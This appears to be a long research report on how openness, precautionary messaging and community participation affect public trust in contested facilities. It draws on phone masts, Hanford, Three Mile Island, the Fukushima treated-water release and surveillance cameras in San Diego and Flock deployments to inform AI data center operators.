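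*RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* (Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test. In March and April 2024, 1,040 people in Germany and 1,129 in Greece read one of three texts. The first explained mobile communications and said that research had found no harm below the limits, though some uncertainties remained. The second added simple advice on reducing exposure from one's own phone. The third also explained the difference between prevention, which addresses a known risk, and precaution, which addresses an unproven one. The researchers hoped this explanation would remove the apparent contradiction between reporting no harm and advising people to reduce their exposure. The table shows average answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

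| Measure | Basic text | Simple advice added | Advice and explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about phones and masts | 3.31 | 3.44 | 3.61 |
| Danger of phones if one takes no precautions | 3.90 | 4.26 | 4.34 |
| Danger of phones if one takes precautions | 3.05 | 3.14 | 3.27 |
| Trust in radiation protection authorities | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.37 |

Simple advice raised only one of the three measures of risk, the danger of using a phone without precautions. That fits the purpose of the advice, which is to make people think precautions might help. People who read it also felt more able to reduce their exposure and found the text more consistent than readers of the basic text. The longest text, which included an explanation, raised all three measures compared with the basic text, so the explanation did not reassure readers overall. But its scores were not significantly higher than those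 for simple advice, so the experiment does not establish that the explanation itself caused the extra worry. People spent longer on the survey when they had more to read, and may have thought harder about the risk or taken the length as a sign that the risk was serious.

Trust did not change significantly in any group. The texts came from a fictional agency, though, so participants had no past dealings with it to make them suspicious. Differences between the countries were much larger than any effect of the texts. Greeks averaged 4.30 for worry and Germans 2.55, about six times the gap between people who read the longest and shortest texts. *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of 1,448 people, found that precautionary advice raised only one measure of risk, and only in Germany.

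Announcing precautions may still be risky for a data center operator, because its neighbors could not carry them out themselves. Such precautions are closer to Switzerland's limits than to advice about headsets, so the Innsbruck experiments are the nearer comparison, even though they are older and much smaller.

### Being told that residents were consulted

In *Informing the public about information and participation strategies*, Wiedemann and Schütz (2008) studied participation again. They asked 225 people in Germany to evaluate a hypothetical decision about where to put a mast, after telling them how the authorities had informed or involved residents. T-Mobile Germany paid for the research and had an interest in knowing whether such efforts prevent conflicts.

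Learning that the authorities had informed residents did not affect anything the researchers measured. Learning that residents had participated in the process affected how transparent it seemed, how far it seemed to consider local concerns, and how well people thought it could resolve an existing conflict. It did not affect perceived risk, trust in the mast's safety, acceptance of the site, or how likely people thought it was that a conflict could be avoided.

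People can evidently change their view of how a decision was made without changing their view of the decision itself. But the experiment tested only the effect of reading about other people's participation. Residents who had helped move a mast from a school to a water tower might feel differently about it from strangers who read that they had. None of the experiments described here followed residents through a real siting process, so they cannot settle whether having a genuine say increases acceptance.

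### Sitefinder and the court case

Britain also tried publishing information about every mast. The Stewart Report recommended a national database and saw public disclosure as essential to allaying health fears, according to The Register (2011). The government set up a website called Sitefinder, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, ran it from the end of 2003. Anyone could enter a postcode and see nearby masts on a map. Mobile companies supplied the data voluntarily, including antenna heights and transmitter power, according to Bath Hacked's *BANES subset of Ofcom legacy mobile phone base station database*.

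Sitefinder showed only approximate locations. In January 2005 an information manager at Health Protection Scotland, part of the National Health Service, asked Ofcom for the precise grid reference of every mast, apparently to study patterns of disease. Ofcom refused, arguing that a full list would help criminals, such as metal thieves and vandals, and infringe the mobile companies' rights in their databases. The companies also feared losing licensing income, and thought landowners might demand higher rents if they could see where a network needed its next mast.

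In 2007 a tribunal ruled that each objection was too weak to outweigh the public interest in disclosure. Ofcom appealed, and the judges had to decide whether two objections could together outweigh that interest when neither did alone. The UK Supreme Court's *Office of Communications v The Information Commissioner* (2010) records that three of the five justices leaned toward letting Ofcom combine them, but that the court referred the question to the European Court of Justice. The European court ruled that public authorities may weigh several grounds for refusal together.

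The case returned to a new tribunal, and in December 2012 the First-tier Tribunal (Information Rights) (2012) again decided in favor of disclosure. It thought the full list would make no significant difference to public safety, because criminals could already find masts on Sitefinder and local councils received grid references that became public. Ofcom had pointed out that mobile companies were willing to give researchers their data for free under a nondisclosure agreement, but the first tribunal had already answered that freedom of information should not depend on companies' goodwill.

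But Sitefinder did depend on it, and by autumn 2007 every mobile company had stopped sending data, partly because of the court case and partly because a mapping business had apparently copied the information. Most later resumed, but Everything Everywhere, formed by a merger of two of the companies, did not. Bath Hacked reports that the last update was in May 2012, and that Ofcom later released a dataset with the grid references. Ofcom eventually closed the website because the companies no longer sent data and the data it had was several years old, according to a notice quoted in WordDisk's *Sitefinder database*. The Scottish request had succeeded in court, but the public lost an up-to-date map. A register that companies were legally required to update would have been less likely to go out of date.

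It is unknown whether Sitefinder made people less worried, since no survey seems to have compared their fears before and after they looked up a mast. The tribunals relied on its value for research and public access to environmental information, neither of which depends on people worrying less.

### The fires of 2020

In spring 2020, arsonists set fire to dozens of phone masts in Britain as a theory circulated that 5G caused COVID-19 or helped it spread. Radio waves cannot carry a virus. Some of the damaged masts did not provide 5G, and one served a temporary hospital in Birmingham. People also threatened and abused telecommunications engineers in the street.

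For *Pylons Ablaze* (2020), Jolley and Paterson surveyed 601 people in Britain about the theory linking 5G to COVID-19 and the attacks on phone masts. Those who believed the theory more strongly tended to be angrier, and angrier people were more likely to think the violence justified and more willing to consider doing something similar. These links were strongest among the most paranoid participants. The same pattern linked a general tendency to believe in conspiracies with approval of violence in general, so it is probably not specific to masts.

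The survey measured everything at a single point in time, so it cannot show that the theory made people angry. Angry people may have found the theory appealing. Approving of an attack in a questionnaire is also very different from committing one. Still, anger is a more specific warning sign than belief, since most people who entertain strange ideas about infrastructure never try to damage it.

Sitefinder's data was about eight years old when the fires began, and arsonists could find masts by sight. The fires therefore do not show that publishing locations leads to attacks, and letting the register lapse does not appear to have prevented them. But attacks on masts have since become a reason not to publish. When someone asked for mast locations in 2023, Ofcom refused on national security grounds. Ofcom's *Location of active mobile phone sites in the UK* (2023) cites government advice about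 sabotage and jamming, a significant number of attacks in recent years, and a plan to move the emergency services onto a commercial network. It also acknowledges that Ireland and France publish their mast locations.

Ofcom now offers only partial information. Its *Numbers of 4G and 5G masts in the United Kingdom* (2026) gives national totals, and its *Bands frequencies and location of mobile masts* gives totals within 1.5 miles of a place but not exact positions. In January 2026 a group of hobbyists launched their own map, which draws on old Sitefinder data, planning applications and information requests, according to ISPreview's *New Map of UK Cellular Coverage Goes Live* (2026). Residents can again look for masts near them, but no official body keeps the map accurate.

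### Location, warning and participation

The measures often grouped together as "openness" do different things. A map shows residents where a mast is, a precaution suggests that the mast may be dangerous, and participation gives residents some control over where it goes. By far the most evidence is on precautionary warnings, and it suggests that they raise perceived risk slightly in some circumstances and do not reliably increase trust. There is no good evidence on whether maps reassure people. Research on participation has tested how people react to descriptions of it, and these can make the process look better without making the mast more welcome.

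A company can easily mix these messages by accident. For example, an operator might tell neighbors that its backup generators stand 300 yards from the school. If it adds that it chose the distance "as a precaution", parents may wonder what it is worried about. If it instead asks them in advance whether 300 yards is enough, and is willing to move the generators, it gives them a say, though some will still object to the data center.

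People should worry more when a risk is real, so an operator whose generators pollute the air should tell the neighbors even if it alarms them. The mast experiments raised concerns about precautions because the evidence of harm was so weak.

Disclosing end uses doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. A resident who learns that a data center handles police video may disapprove without feeling less safe. The mast experiments measured whether people felt endangered, so they are a poor guide to her reaction.

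## What do nuclear sites show about opening up after years of secrecy?

Scientists had looked for a danger from the masts and found none, but the danger at Hanford, a plutonium plant in Washington State, was real. In the 1940s, children drank milk contaminated with radioactive iodine from the plant, and the managers knew but warned no one. When the US government opened the files four decades later, residents learned that the worst suspicions about the plant had been reasonable. Other nuclear sites have tried to earn trust by sharing control, such as by letting neighbors take their own measurements or giving towns the right to refuse.

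### Hanford's 19,000 pages

Hanford made nearly two-thirds of the plutonium for US nuclear weapons. On February 27, 1986, the Department of Energy released 19,000 pages of documents about the plant, most of them previously secret or otherwise unavailable, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Destructive Legacy of Plutonium Reprocessing*. James Thomas, who wrote the article, was a citizen activist on Hanford issues, but he draws heavily on the government's own monitoring reports.

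The department agreed to the release only after a long internal debate, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Nagasaki bomb was the opening act of Hanford's nuclear mission*. Thousands more pages followed, though the newspaper's lawyers had to fight in court for some of the most sensitive. Its reporters calculated from the first batch that Hanford's chimneys had released nearly 1 million curies of radioactive iodine between 1944 and 1957 (a curie is a unit of radioactivity). The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania released 15 to 24 curies of radioactive iodine.

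Hanford's releases came from routine operations, not accidents. The iodine settled on pasture, cows concentrated it in their milk, and it collected in the thyroid glands of children who drank the milk, where radiation raises the risk of cancer later in life. Thomas writes that managers knew about the milk within a year of starting the plant and decided against telling the public. They also avoided collecting some samples for fear of causing concern.

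The managers had military reasons for secrecy. Hanford made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb, and figures for its releases might have helped Soviet analysts estimate its output during the Cold War. But officials could have warned parents about the milk without publishing any figures. Disclosure in 1945 would have let families protect their children, but it came in 1986, when they could only learn what had happened. Los Alamos, by comparison, admitted that it planned weapons research in Ypsilanti Township before the computing center was built.

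### Four years to an admission

The department took another four years to officially acknowledge what the documents implied, that the radiation could have affected residents' health. Energy Secretary James Watkins did so in July 1990, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. The 1986 document release was also incomplete. GAO's *DOE's Handling of Hanford Reservation Iodine Information* (1988) examined why the department had not disclosed until August 1987 that there was radioactive iodine beneath the site, which was then a candidate for the country's nuclear waste repository.

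Residents wanted to know how much radiation they had received. The department first gave this study to a laboratory run by Battelle, a longtime Hanford contractor. After complaints about a conflict of interest, it appointed an outside panel to guide the work in 1988, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took over the funding in 1992. The researchers established that as many as two million people had received potentially harmful doses. But they had to estimate the doses with computer models because the plant had taken too few samples over 40 years. Secrecy had left a permanent gap in the evidence, making it harder to prove that Hanford had caused a particular illness or to reassure people that it had not caused theirs.

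A second study examined whether children exposed to the iodine later had more thyroid disease. On January 28, 1999, the CDC and its researchers in Seattle announced draft results from 3,441 people, which showed no link, and told residents they should feel reassured. The Spokesman-Review reported that critics found several errors, including mistakes in the dose estimates that forced the CDC to recalculate most participants' doses. Trisha Pritikin, who was born near the plant and lost her parents and brother to thyroid-related cancers, told the newspaper that she "fought back" when she heard the news.

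National Research Council reviewers thought the study was well designed but that the researchers had presented its findings as more conclusive than they were, according to the Health Physics Society (1999). The CDC had published the draft earlier than planned because the public was so interested. Scott Davis, the chief researcher, later agreed that they should have waited for other scientists to review it. Announcing the findings without conveying enough of their uncertainty was a failure of openness as well as caution.

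The CDC had asked the reviewers how to communicate better, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the HTDS Draft Final Report*. The agency answered their recommendations in CDC's *Responses to Recommendations From the National Academy of Sciences* (2002). The final HTDS report, published the same year, still found no increase in thyroid cancer, but critics argued that the analysis didn't properly account for uncertainty in the doses. Another federal health agency, ATSDR (2006), could not reach a definitive conclusion about the health effects of Hanford's releases.

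After the first dose estimates came out in 1990, former residents sued the companies that had run the plant. There were as many as 5,000 claimants at one point, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Hanford downwinders legal battle is closing*. Juries decided six cases in 2005, and the residents won two. The last major group settled for undisclosed amounts in 2015, the Exchange Monitor reported. The government had promised to cover the contractors' legal costs, and the litigation had cost it more than $70 million by the time Thomas wrote, compared with about $53 million for the two studies.

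King (2015) reported in *Hanford downwinders case ends after decades in court* that many of the people who lived downwind were still skeptical of the government when the lawsuit ended. No one seems to have surveyed residents' trust before and after 1986, so it is impossible to say how much of this skepticism came from the secrecy, the illnesses, the thyroid study or 24 years in court. Claimants are also more likely than their neighbors to be angry. But the 1999 dispute suggests that late disclosure changes how people receive later statements, because a finding of no harm sounded to many residents like what the government had always told them.

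### Slovic's asymmetry principle

A common explanation for cases like Hanford is that people lose trust more quickly than they gain it, which the psychologist Paul Slovic named the asymmetry principle. *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) drew on a study in which people read 45 pieces of news about a nuclear power plant, such as reports of good or poor record keeping. They rated how much each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers.

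Slovic reported only how many people chose the most extreme answers. In *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, Eiser and White (2006) reanalyzed all the answers on a scale from −7 to +7. Bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average, while good news raised it by 3.07. Falsified records and drunken employees did the most damage. The good news that raised trust most was a local board with the authority to close the plant. Giving the community access to the plant's records also raised trust, but by less.

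Slovic suggested that bad events are easier to notice than good ones, because an accident happens on a particular day, while a year without one is many days on which nothing seems to happen. People also tend to pay more attention to negative information.

But most of the participants probably disliked nuclear power already, and people tend to accept news that fits what they believe. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, tried to separate the two explanations by asking 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. People with clear views for or against it interpreted events to fit those views. Bad news still had more effect than good news only among the undecided. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys about nuclear power and the food supply, which also found that both the type of news and people's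 initial trust mattered.

White and Eiser then presented the same six good and six bad events as news about either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed less negatively. Bad news had more effect than good news for the nuclear industry, but less for the pharmaceutical industry. This is hard to explain if trust is always fragile. So are the results of a survey that Eiser and colleagues sent out shortly before the 1986 Chernobyl accident. When they contacted the same people again afterward, opposition to nuclear power had risen only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still strongly predicted their later ones.

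In a small follow-up study, a good policy, such as careful employee training, raised trust by 1.69 points on a scale up to 3, while a single good event raised it by only 0.83. A bad policy lowered trust about as much as a good one raised it. A company might therefore gain more trust from a standing rule to publish its records than from one open day. But participants were told to treat each policy as real, whereas residents must decide whether to believe a company's announcement.

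Bad behavior also seems to affect trust more than good behavior when people experience it, but not when they read about it. Zhu, Yao and Jiang (2023), in *Vulnerability or resilience?*, asked Chinese students to play a game in which they could take a safe 10 yuan or let a partner divide a larger sum. A fair partner would give them 15 yuan and a selfish one 8. The partners were in fact computer programs. Meeting a selfish partner made students less willing to take the chance by 1.32 points on a 9-point scale, while meeting a fair one made them more willing by 0.40 points. That difference was on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.050). In a second study, students read a description of how people behaved instead, and good and bad information had similar effects.

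If this holds outside the laboratory, people who lived through Hanford would lose more trust than strangers who read about it. The asymmetry principle is a reasonable warning to an institution whose neighbors have caught it hiding something. But it doesn't rule out recovery, and an institution that people already like may recover quite well.

### Neighbors with Geiger counters

After the Three Mile Island accident, few local people believed either Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversaw it. The plant still had to release about 44,000 curies of krypton, a radioactive gas trapped in the damaged reactor's building. At public meetings, residents asked for their own radiation detectors. One county had already dropped a plan for independent monitoring after learning it would cost more than $100,000.

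*The Citizen Radiation Monitoring Program for the TMI Area* (Baratta, Gricar and Jester, 1981) describes a different solution, which the Department of Energy paid for. Officials in 12 communities near Three Mile Island nominated 51 residents, including teachers, police officers, secretaries and retirees. Pennsylvania State University researchers trained them for 36 hours in radiation and how to measure it, and took them to a research reactor to practice. The organizers kept the utility and the NRC out of the group that ran the program, and avoided arguing for or against nuclear power.

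Each community then operated its own monitoring station. Volunteers read the instruments every day and posted the results where neighbors could see them. A state official collected the paper charts, checked them and sent out a summary. During the two weeks of gas releases in the summer of 1980, 10 of the 12 stations detected krypton. The largest total skin dose recorded at any station was 0.105 millirem. Someone exposed for a year to the highest concentration regulators allowed in public areas would receive 500 millirem. The readings broadly agreed with those of government agencies.

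The instruments were unreliable, and volunteers sometimes missed a day. Between May and early July, about 80 of roughly 500 possible daily reports were missing. Errors in the other reports were mostly minor.

Volunteers filled in a survey on the first and last days of the course. By the end, they agreed more strongly that they had enough information to judge their own safety (3.4 on a five-point scale, up from 2.9) and that they could get accurate information about local radiation (2.9, up from 2.5). They were also less likely to think local radiation levels were unsafe. They rated organizations as sources of information from 1 (excellent) to 5 (never trustworthy).

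| Source of information | Before the course | After the course | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania State University | 2.0 | 1.8 | No |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 2.7 | 2.2 | Yes |
| Department of Energy | 3.0 | 2.8 | No |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 3.3 | 3.5 | No |
| Metropolitan Edison | 3.9 | 3.6 | No |

The course made volunteers more confident in their own judgment but did not measurably improve their opinion of the institutions they were checking. Opinion improved significantly only for the Environmental Protection Agency, which supplied and maintained some of the instruments. The survey covered only about 50 volunteers, so it could have missed moderate changes.

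The survey also came too early to measure the effect of monitoring. Volunteers completed it about two weeks after the course began, before the stations were running and more than two months before the gas releases. It had no comparison group, and the people who ran the program wrote the evaluation. Baratta and colleagues conclude that the program gave the wider public a credible source of information, but their evidence is interviews with volunteers and officials. The mayor of Middletown, one of those interviewed, thought the program had done a great deal to ease tension. Some news outlets never reported the readings because they were already getting figures from the government and the utility.

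The volunteers could measure the krypton but had no say in the NRC's decision on whether the plant could release it. Residents still wanted independent readings long after the releases. In 1990, fifteen homeowners downwind set up their own monitoring network, according to *Monitoring local radiation monitoring in the US* (1990) in the anti-nuclear bulletin Nuclear Monitor. Two years later, the activist Eric Epstein reached a settlement with the plant's operator that created a permanent monitoring system, which the nonprofit EFMR Monitoring runs.

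The Department of Energy set up a similar network around the Nevada Test Site, where it tested nuclear weapons. Since 1981, residents of nearby towns, many of them science teachers, have looked after monitoring stations, and a state research institute publishes the readings. France has a local information commission at each major nuclear site, made up of elected officials, environmental groups, trade unions and experts. A 2006 law entitled the commissions to get information from operators and order their own studies. Both arrangements have lasted for decades, which suggests their members find them useful. But there seems to be no before-and-after survey showing that either raised trust among people nearby.

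### Towns that could refuse nuclear waste

Hanford was one of three finalists for the US nuclear waste repository until 1987, when Congress told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Nevada's governor formally objected in 2002, but Congress overrode the objection. Nevada kept opposing the project, and the Obama administration abandoned it. Sweden and Finland chose sites in towns that had agreed to accept the waste.

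| | Yucca Mountain, Nevada | Forsmark, Sweden | Olkiluoto, Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the host refuse? | The state could object, but Congress could override it | The municipality could | The municipality could |
| Nuclear power plant already there? | No, though weapons tests took place next door | Yes | Yes |
| Money | Annual payments if the state gave up its right to object, which it refused to do | Local investment worth up to 2 billion kronor, three-quarters of it for the town that was not chosen | Tax revenue and help with a new home for the elderly |
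| Local decision | Opposed | Council approved in 2020 | Council approved in 2000 |

Openness and a veto evidently do not guarantee that a town will accept a waste site, so Scandinavian openness may not fully explain the difference. The Swedish waste company published its studies and spent years meeting residents, and municipalities received money to hire their own experts. But Storuman and Malå, two northern Swedish towns without reactors, had similar information and the same power to refuse. Both voted no in referendums in the 1990s, and the company went elsewhere. In Finland, too, support was stronger in the towns that already had reactors than in the other candidates.

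Familiarity with nuclear power probably explains more. Many people in Forsmark's municipality knew someone who worked at the plant, and the waste was already in the area. Some people near Yucca Mountain were also familiar with nuclear work, and officials in Nye County, where the site is, were more favorable to the project than the rest of the state. But Nevadans had also heard the government's assurances about fallout from weapons tests, so familiarity could also count against a project.

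Money seems to have mattered less. Nevada turned it down, and in Sweden most of it went to the town that wasn't chosen, so it was not simply a payment for accepting the waste. The money may still have made both finalists more eager to take part.

The veto could have changed how people used the information. A Swedish council could read a study of the bedrock and still say no. Nevada's officials couldn't refuse, so they had to use any flaw they found in a study to fight the project. Participants in Slovic's study also gave the most weight to a board that could close the plant. But three countries are too few to separate the effect of the veto from that of familiarity. The siting cases provide little evidence that openness alone wins acceptance, though they are consistent with the idea that openness helps when people can act on what they learn.

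### The treated water from Fukushima

In August 2023, the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, where three reactors melted down in 2011, began releasing treated water into the Pacific. The treatment removes most radioactive substances but not tritium, a form of hydrogen. The month before, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear agency, had concluded that the plan met international safety standards and that its effect on people and the environment would be negligible. The agency also checks the releases as they happen.

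A Kyodo News poll published less than two weeks after the report found that 80.3% of respondents considered the government's explanation insufficient (Asia Economy's *80% of Japanese Citizens Say Government Explanation on Fukushima Contaminated Water Discharge*). In a survey from January to March 2024, about 70% supported the method of release, but 68% still thought the explanations were inadequate (Asia Economy's *68% of Japanese People Say Explanation of Fukushima Contaminated Water Discharge*). Different organizations ran the two polls, so the apparent fall in dissatisfaction may mean little. The second poll is more useful because it shows that many people accepted the release while remaining dissatisfied with the explanations.

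Acceptance was higher still among Japanese university students about a year after the releases began. *Recognition of Japanese university students one year after the discharge* (Matsunaga, Amir and colleagues, 2026) found that 85.7% of 1,453 students accepted the releases. Students who accepted them were more likely to think that the government provided accurate information, and to be studying science. People near the plant were more worried. *Differences in community awareness regarding the discharge of treated water* found that about 60% of residents in two towns, Tomioka and Okuma, were concerned, and that men's odds of being concerned were about half women's.

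South Koreans were much more suspicious to begin with. Koo's *93% of Koreans Say Fukushima Food Is Risky After Contaminated Water Discharge* reports a University of Tokyo survey of internet users in March 2022, in which 93% of South Korean respondents regarded food from Fukushima as dangerous, compared with 36% in Japan. In an earlier survey of 1,045 South Korean adults, reported in *Factors associated with the risk perception and purchase decisions of Fukushima-related food* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2017), 68.8% said they would not buy Japanese seafood with no detectable radioactivity. Both surveys predate the IAEA's report, so they can't show whether it helped. But the second suggests that a clean test result would persuade only a minority, whoever carried out the test.

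The South Korean government did not dispute the science but would not endorse the plan, according to APLN's *Fukushima Water Release*. Eoh, Choi and colleagues (2026) later used a national survey to study how South Koreans' trust in government and in information was related to their fear of the water, in *Role of government and information trust in public perception of environmental risk*. This survey and the Japanese ones looked for associations, so they can't show whether the IAEA's work changed anyone's mind.

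China banned all Japanese seafood on the day the releases began. The state-run newspaper Global Times had surveyed 11,633 people in 11 countries beforehand and reported that 86% viewed the plan negatively. Asia Economy's *Chinese State Media Survey on Japan's Radioactive Water Discharge* pointed out that the newspaper published this figure just before the IAEA's report was due. The survey is weak evidence of public opinion because Global Times was campaigning against the plan. Analysts in its article *Over 80% of respondents think Japan's nuclear-contaminated water dump plan 'irresponsible'* also urged other countries to be vigilant in case the IAEA approved the plan.

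Readers who took that advice had a reason to reject the report before seeing it. *Japan defends neutrality of IAEA report on Fukushima* (The Star, 2023) reports that the Japanese government also had to deny pressuring the agency for a favorable verdict. Whether an outside inspection reassures people depends on whether they trust the inspector, and the same would be true of AI facilities. The Pulitzer Center describes a Chinese physics student who at first trusted the safety standards but began to question the scientific institutions behind them as she read more posts condemning Japan. Hers is only one case, but it shows that doubts about a project can spread to whoever certifies it.

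Japan and the IAEA later let other countries take part more directly. Under an agreement in September 2024, foreign experts collected seawater near the plant alongside the agency's staff, and the IAEA's director general said that this was increasing trust in the region. He was judging his own agency's program, and no survey seems to have tested his claim. China resumed some imports of Japanese seafood in June 2025, after its own scientists took samples, but halted them again that November during a dispute with Japan over Taiwan.

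## What happened when the real uses of surveillance equipment came out?

Residents often don't know what surveillance equipment is doing, whereas everyone knew that the Fukushima plant was releasing water, so people there argued about whether the water was safe. People in San Diego, in many towns with license plate readers and around a US intelligence data center in Utah suspected that the authorities were not telling them everything, and they were at least partly right. The real uses came out through records requests, audits, leaks and journalism. Acceptance often fell afterward, but that doesn't mean the disclosures were a mistake.

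### San Diego's streetlights

In December 2016 the San Diego City Council unanimously approved a contract with a General Electric (GE) subsidiary to fit about 8,600 streetlights with energy-saving lamps and put sensors on about 4,200 of them. GE lent the city $30 million, which the city expected to repay from its lower electricity bills. The sensors would monitor traffic, parking and the weather. According to Voice of San Diego, a local news site, staff recommended "immediate action" and the hearings lasted a few minutes. Council members asked mainly about the loan's interest rate and about maintenance.

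Each sensor unit also contained a camera that kept video for five days before recording over it. Software turned the video into anonymous data, such as the size and speed of a passing vehicle. The city published the data but not the video. In August 2018 detectives realized that one of the cameras overlooked the scene of a downtown killing and asked for the footage. By January 2020 they had requested video in more than 200 investigations, according to the *Report on Intelligent Cities Street Lights* (San Diego City Attorney's Office, 2020). These included 44 homicides or attempted homicides, but also 11 cases of vandalism and one of illegal dumping.

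The police wrote their own rules for using the video in March 2019, seven months after their first request. The city held its first community meeting about the cameras more than two years after approving them. Two councilmen who had voted for the project learned from a reporter that the police had access. One of them, Chris Cate, remembered staff assuring him that the police could not get the raw video. Erik Caldwell, a senior city official, admitted that the city "could have done a better job of communicating the change".

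Over five days in May and June 2020, police accessed the streetlight system at least 35 times in connection with Black Lives Matter protests, according to Goodman and Paul (2020) in *San Diego, Street Smarts and Surveillance*. The contract expired that June, and in September the city decided to switch off the sensors, including the cameras, until it had a law to govern them. But it could not disable the cameras without also turning off the lamps, and the company that had taken over the system from GE would not fix this until the city met its financial commitments.

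The San Diego Police Department's *Cases Using Streetlight Footage* reports that detectives obtained evidence from the streetlight cameras 322 times and called it critical or helpful 185 times. The footage also helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had fatally shot a fleeing man. Residents had no chance to weigh these benefits against the loss of privacy before the police began using the cameras.

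### When does a use change?

It is debatable whether police access to the cameras departed from the purpose announced at approval. The San Diego city attorney argued that nobody had hidden the police use. The ordinance listed "public safety" among the purposes of the lights, and the contract described a service that gave access to photos and video. A page in the council's documents listed "Surveillance" alongside parking and pedestrian planning. Goodman and Paul partly agree, and describe the case as "intrusive data-gathering in plain sight".

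According to the documents alone, the use had not changed. But city officials had described the project as a way to save energy and study traffic, and council members had voted on that understanding. People learn little from a disclosure on one page of a thick packet, but officials can later cite it to argue that everyone knew. To judge whether a use has changed, it is better to compare it with what people reasonably understood at approval than with what the contract technically allowed.

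San Diego needed no new equipment to change how it used its cameras. They could already record video, the police had a good reason to want it, and no law prevented them from asking. The change was also gradual. Few people would object to using the video to solve a murder, but once the police had a procedure for requesting it, they could request it for vandalism cases too.

AI data centers are even easier to repurpose than cameras, since the same chips can run almost any software. A company therefore needs to announce its promises about future use honestly and give outsiders some way to check them.

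### What Flock's search logs showed

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, makes cameras that photograph passing cars and read their license plates. Police can search the records to see where a car has been. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) reports that the company has more than 120,000 cameras across the United States. More than 5,000 law enforcement agencies were customers in February 2026, according to Michigan Public.

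Police departments can share their cameras with one another, so a detective in Texas may be able to search for a car in Ohio. The system logs searches, including the reasons officers give, and these logs let outsiders discover uses that towns had not announced. Logs obtained under Colorado's public records law showed that officers had searched Denver's data more than 1,400 times in a year on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to SlashGear's *Cities Are Fighting Back Against The Law-Breaking Flock License Plate Cameras*.

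Fortune (2026) reported that police in Dayton, Ohio, found more than 7,000 immigration-related searches by outside agencies. The city had already stopped using its 72 cameras, but officials covered them with black trash bags to reassure residents, who could not tell by looking whether a camera was on.

Some towns had tried to prevent this kind of use. The police chief in Mountain View, California, had designed a pilot program that prohibited access for immigration enforcement and sharing with other states. Mayors Innovation Project's *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (2026) reports that an audit found the system had not enforced these limits. The city shut down all 30 cameras, and the council ended the contract days later.

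Officials in Pflugerville, Texas, had assured residents that nationwide sharing of the city's camera data was off. Records requested by a resident, Sam Aly, showed that 459 outside agencies had searched the cameras almost 1.6 million times between February and August 2026, while the city's own police had made 5,078 searches, according to Hoodline's *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* (2026).

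Most of the 1.6 million searches in Pflugerville's log probably had nothing to do with the city, because an officer who searches every shared camera in the country leaves an entry in each town's log. But the log still proved that the city's assurance was wrong.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, deactivated and removed its 16 Flock cameras in October 2025. A month later, the company told the city that Flock technicians had installed two more because nobody had canceled an old work order. The City of Cambridge (2025) called this a "material breach of our trust" and terminated the contract.

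### Where Flock stands at the end of 2026

Between the beginning of 2025 and October 22, 2026, 284 local governments canceled or declined to renew contracts for license plate readers, according to the Institute for Justice (2026). The institute is suing two cities over the cameras, so it has an interest in showing that they are unpopular, but its database links to a source for each case. The count excludes places that only paused their cameras or switched to another supplier. Cancellations accelerated in the summer. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports that the campaign group Secure Justice counted 90 in August alone.

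In early December, Flock announced that it was cutting 28% of its staff, nearly 400 jobs, after growing more slowly than expected, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce* (2026). It had already made cuts in October. Still, most of its customers seem to have kept their cameras, even allowing for the difference between counting governments and counting police agencies. Some residents want the cameras too. *After Flock came to Hillcrest, hate crimes dropped* (Sitton, 2026) reports that some people in San Diego's Hillcrest neighborhood credit them with a fall in hate crimes, although the community is divided.

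Flock has also changed its rules. According to a later Fortune report (2026), it now keeps data for a week by default instead of a month, and officers must give a case code to search it. Flock told Fortune in March that it had a filter to block immigration-related searches throughout California. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, it said that by the end of 2026 it would require all police customers to use a tool that flags unusual searches. Reviews using that tool had been linked to the arrests of several officers accused of abusing the system.

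### Did disclosure fail?

Disclosure of the search logs badly damaged public acceptance of the cameras. The police chief of Martinsville, Virginia, gave up his city's contract because "we just can't convince the public to trust the Flock system", so the disclosure failed if its aim was to keep the equipment in place.

But the records showed that residents of Pflugerville and Mountain View who trusted the limits on sharing had been relying on false assurances. Disclosure worked as it should there by reducing unwarranted trust. It also gave councils the evidence to act and pushed Flock to introduce safeguards that it might not otherwise have adopted. It is unclear whether trust will recover under the new rules, since no one seems to have surveyed a town's residents before and after it published its logs.

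The logs can't be counted as a complete success, partly because they record only the reason an officer typed, and a false or vague reason could hide an improper search. A Washington Post investigation cited by Fortune found more than 50 officers who had been accused, charged or convicted of misusing license plate readers, in some cases to track former partners. An officer tracking a former partner is unlikely to log the true reason.

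Keeping logs can also put a company at a disadvantage. Critics can find less evidence against a supplier with poor records, and a town that switches to one may feel safer without being safer. Requiring every supplier to keep comparable logs would remove that disadvantage.

Finally, some local governments gave up license plate readers even though nobody had found abuse there. The Institute for Justice's database includes Sterling, Illinois, which canceled because of growing misuse nationwide. Richmond, Virginia, decided not to renew partly because the readers were less useful once other local governments had stopped using them. These decisions may have been reasonable, since both cities used the same system as the places where abuse was found. But a data center company that is honest about its own customers could similarly lose support because of what another company concealed.

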